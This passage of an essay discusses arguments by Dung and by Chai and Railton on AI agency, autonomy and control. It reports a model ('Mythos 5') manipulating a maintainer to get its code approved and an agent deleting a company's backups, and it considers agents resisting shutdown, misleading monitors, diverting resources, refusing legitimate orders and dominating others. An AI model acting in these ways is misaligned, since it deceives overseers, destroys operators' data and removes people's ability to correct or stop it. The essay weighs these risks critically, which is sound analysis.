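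Dung doesn't claim that a system without autonomy or efficacy is safe. People could use it to harm others, or it could deceive them into acting for it. The test of Mythos 5 shows how that might happen. The model tried to manipulate a maintainer because it needed him to approve its code. Requiring human approval protects people much less if the person approving can't tell what they are approving.

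Chai and Railton hold that the features that make agency useful also make it risky. A passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and the car must work out the route and avoid accidents without asking her about every turn. Greater independence can also help a system learn. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. But a system that can choose its own means can also choose dangerous ones, such as preventing people from switching it off, misleading those who monitor it or secretly diverting resources to itself.

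This is persuasive, but usefulness and risk don't have to rise together in every decision. A self-driving taxi can't wait for permission to brake, but deleting a company's backups is rarely urgent. Requiring a person's approval for that one command would have delayed the PocketOS agent by a few minutes without reducing its ability to plan. Because efficacy and planning are separate dimensions, engineers can restrict what a system does in the few cases where mistakes are irreversible.

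Chai and Railton doubt that human control is enough, because some of the people in control will have bad purposes. They want AI agents to have some judgement of their own, and point out that children begin to resist requests they see as harmful or unfair at the age of three or four, even when the requests come from adults. Such judgement would be valuable if a dictator told an agent to spy on his critics. But an agent that can refuse a wicked order can also refuse a legitimate one, such as an order to shut down, so this proposal brings back the uncertainty about intentionality.

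They also hope that AI agents would have their own reasons to accept common rules. An agent needs some security and resources to pursue its goals, so it would want protection from any agent powerful enough to dominate the rest. Hobbes made a similar argument about people, but he assumed they are roughly equal, since even the strongest man has to sleep. An AI system far more powerful than everyone else would have much less to gain from mutual restraint, and that is the kind of system people fear most.
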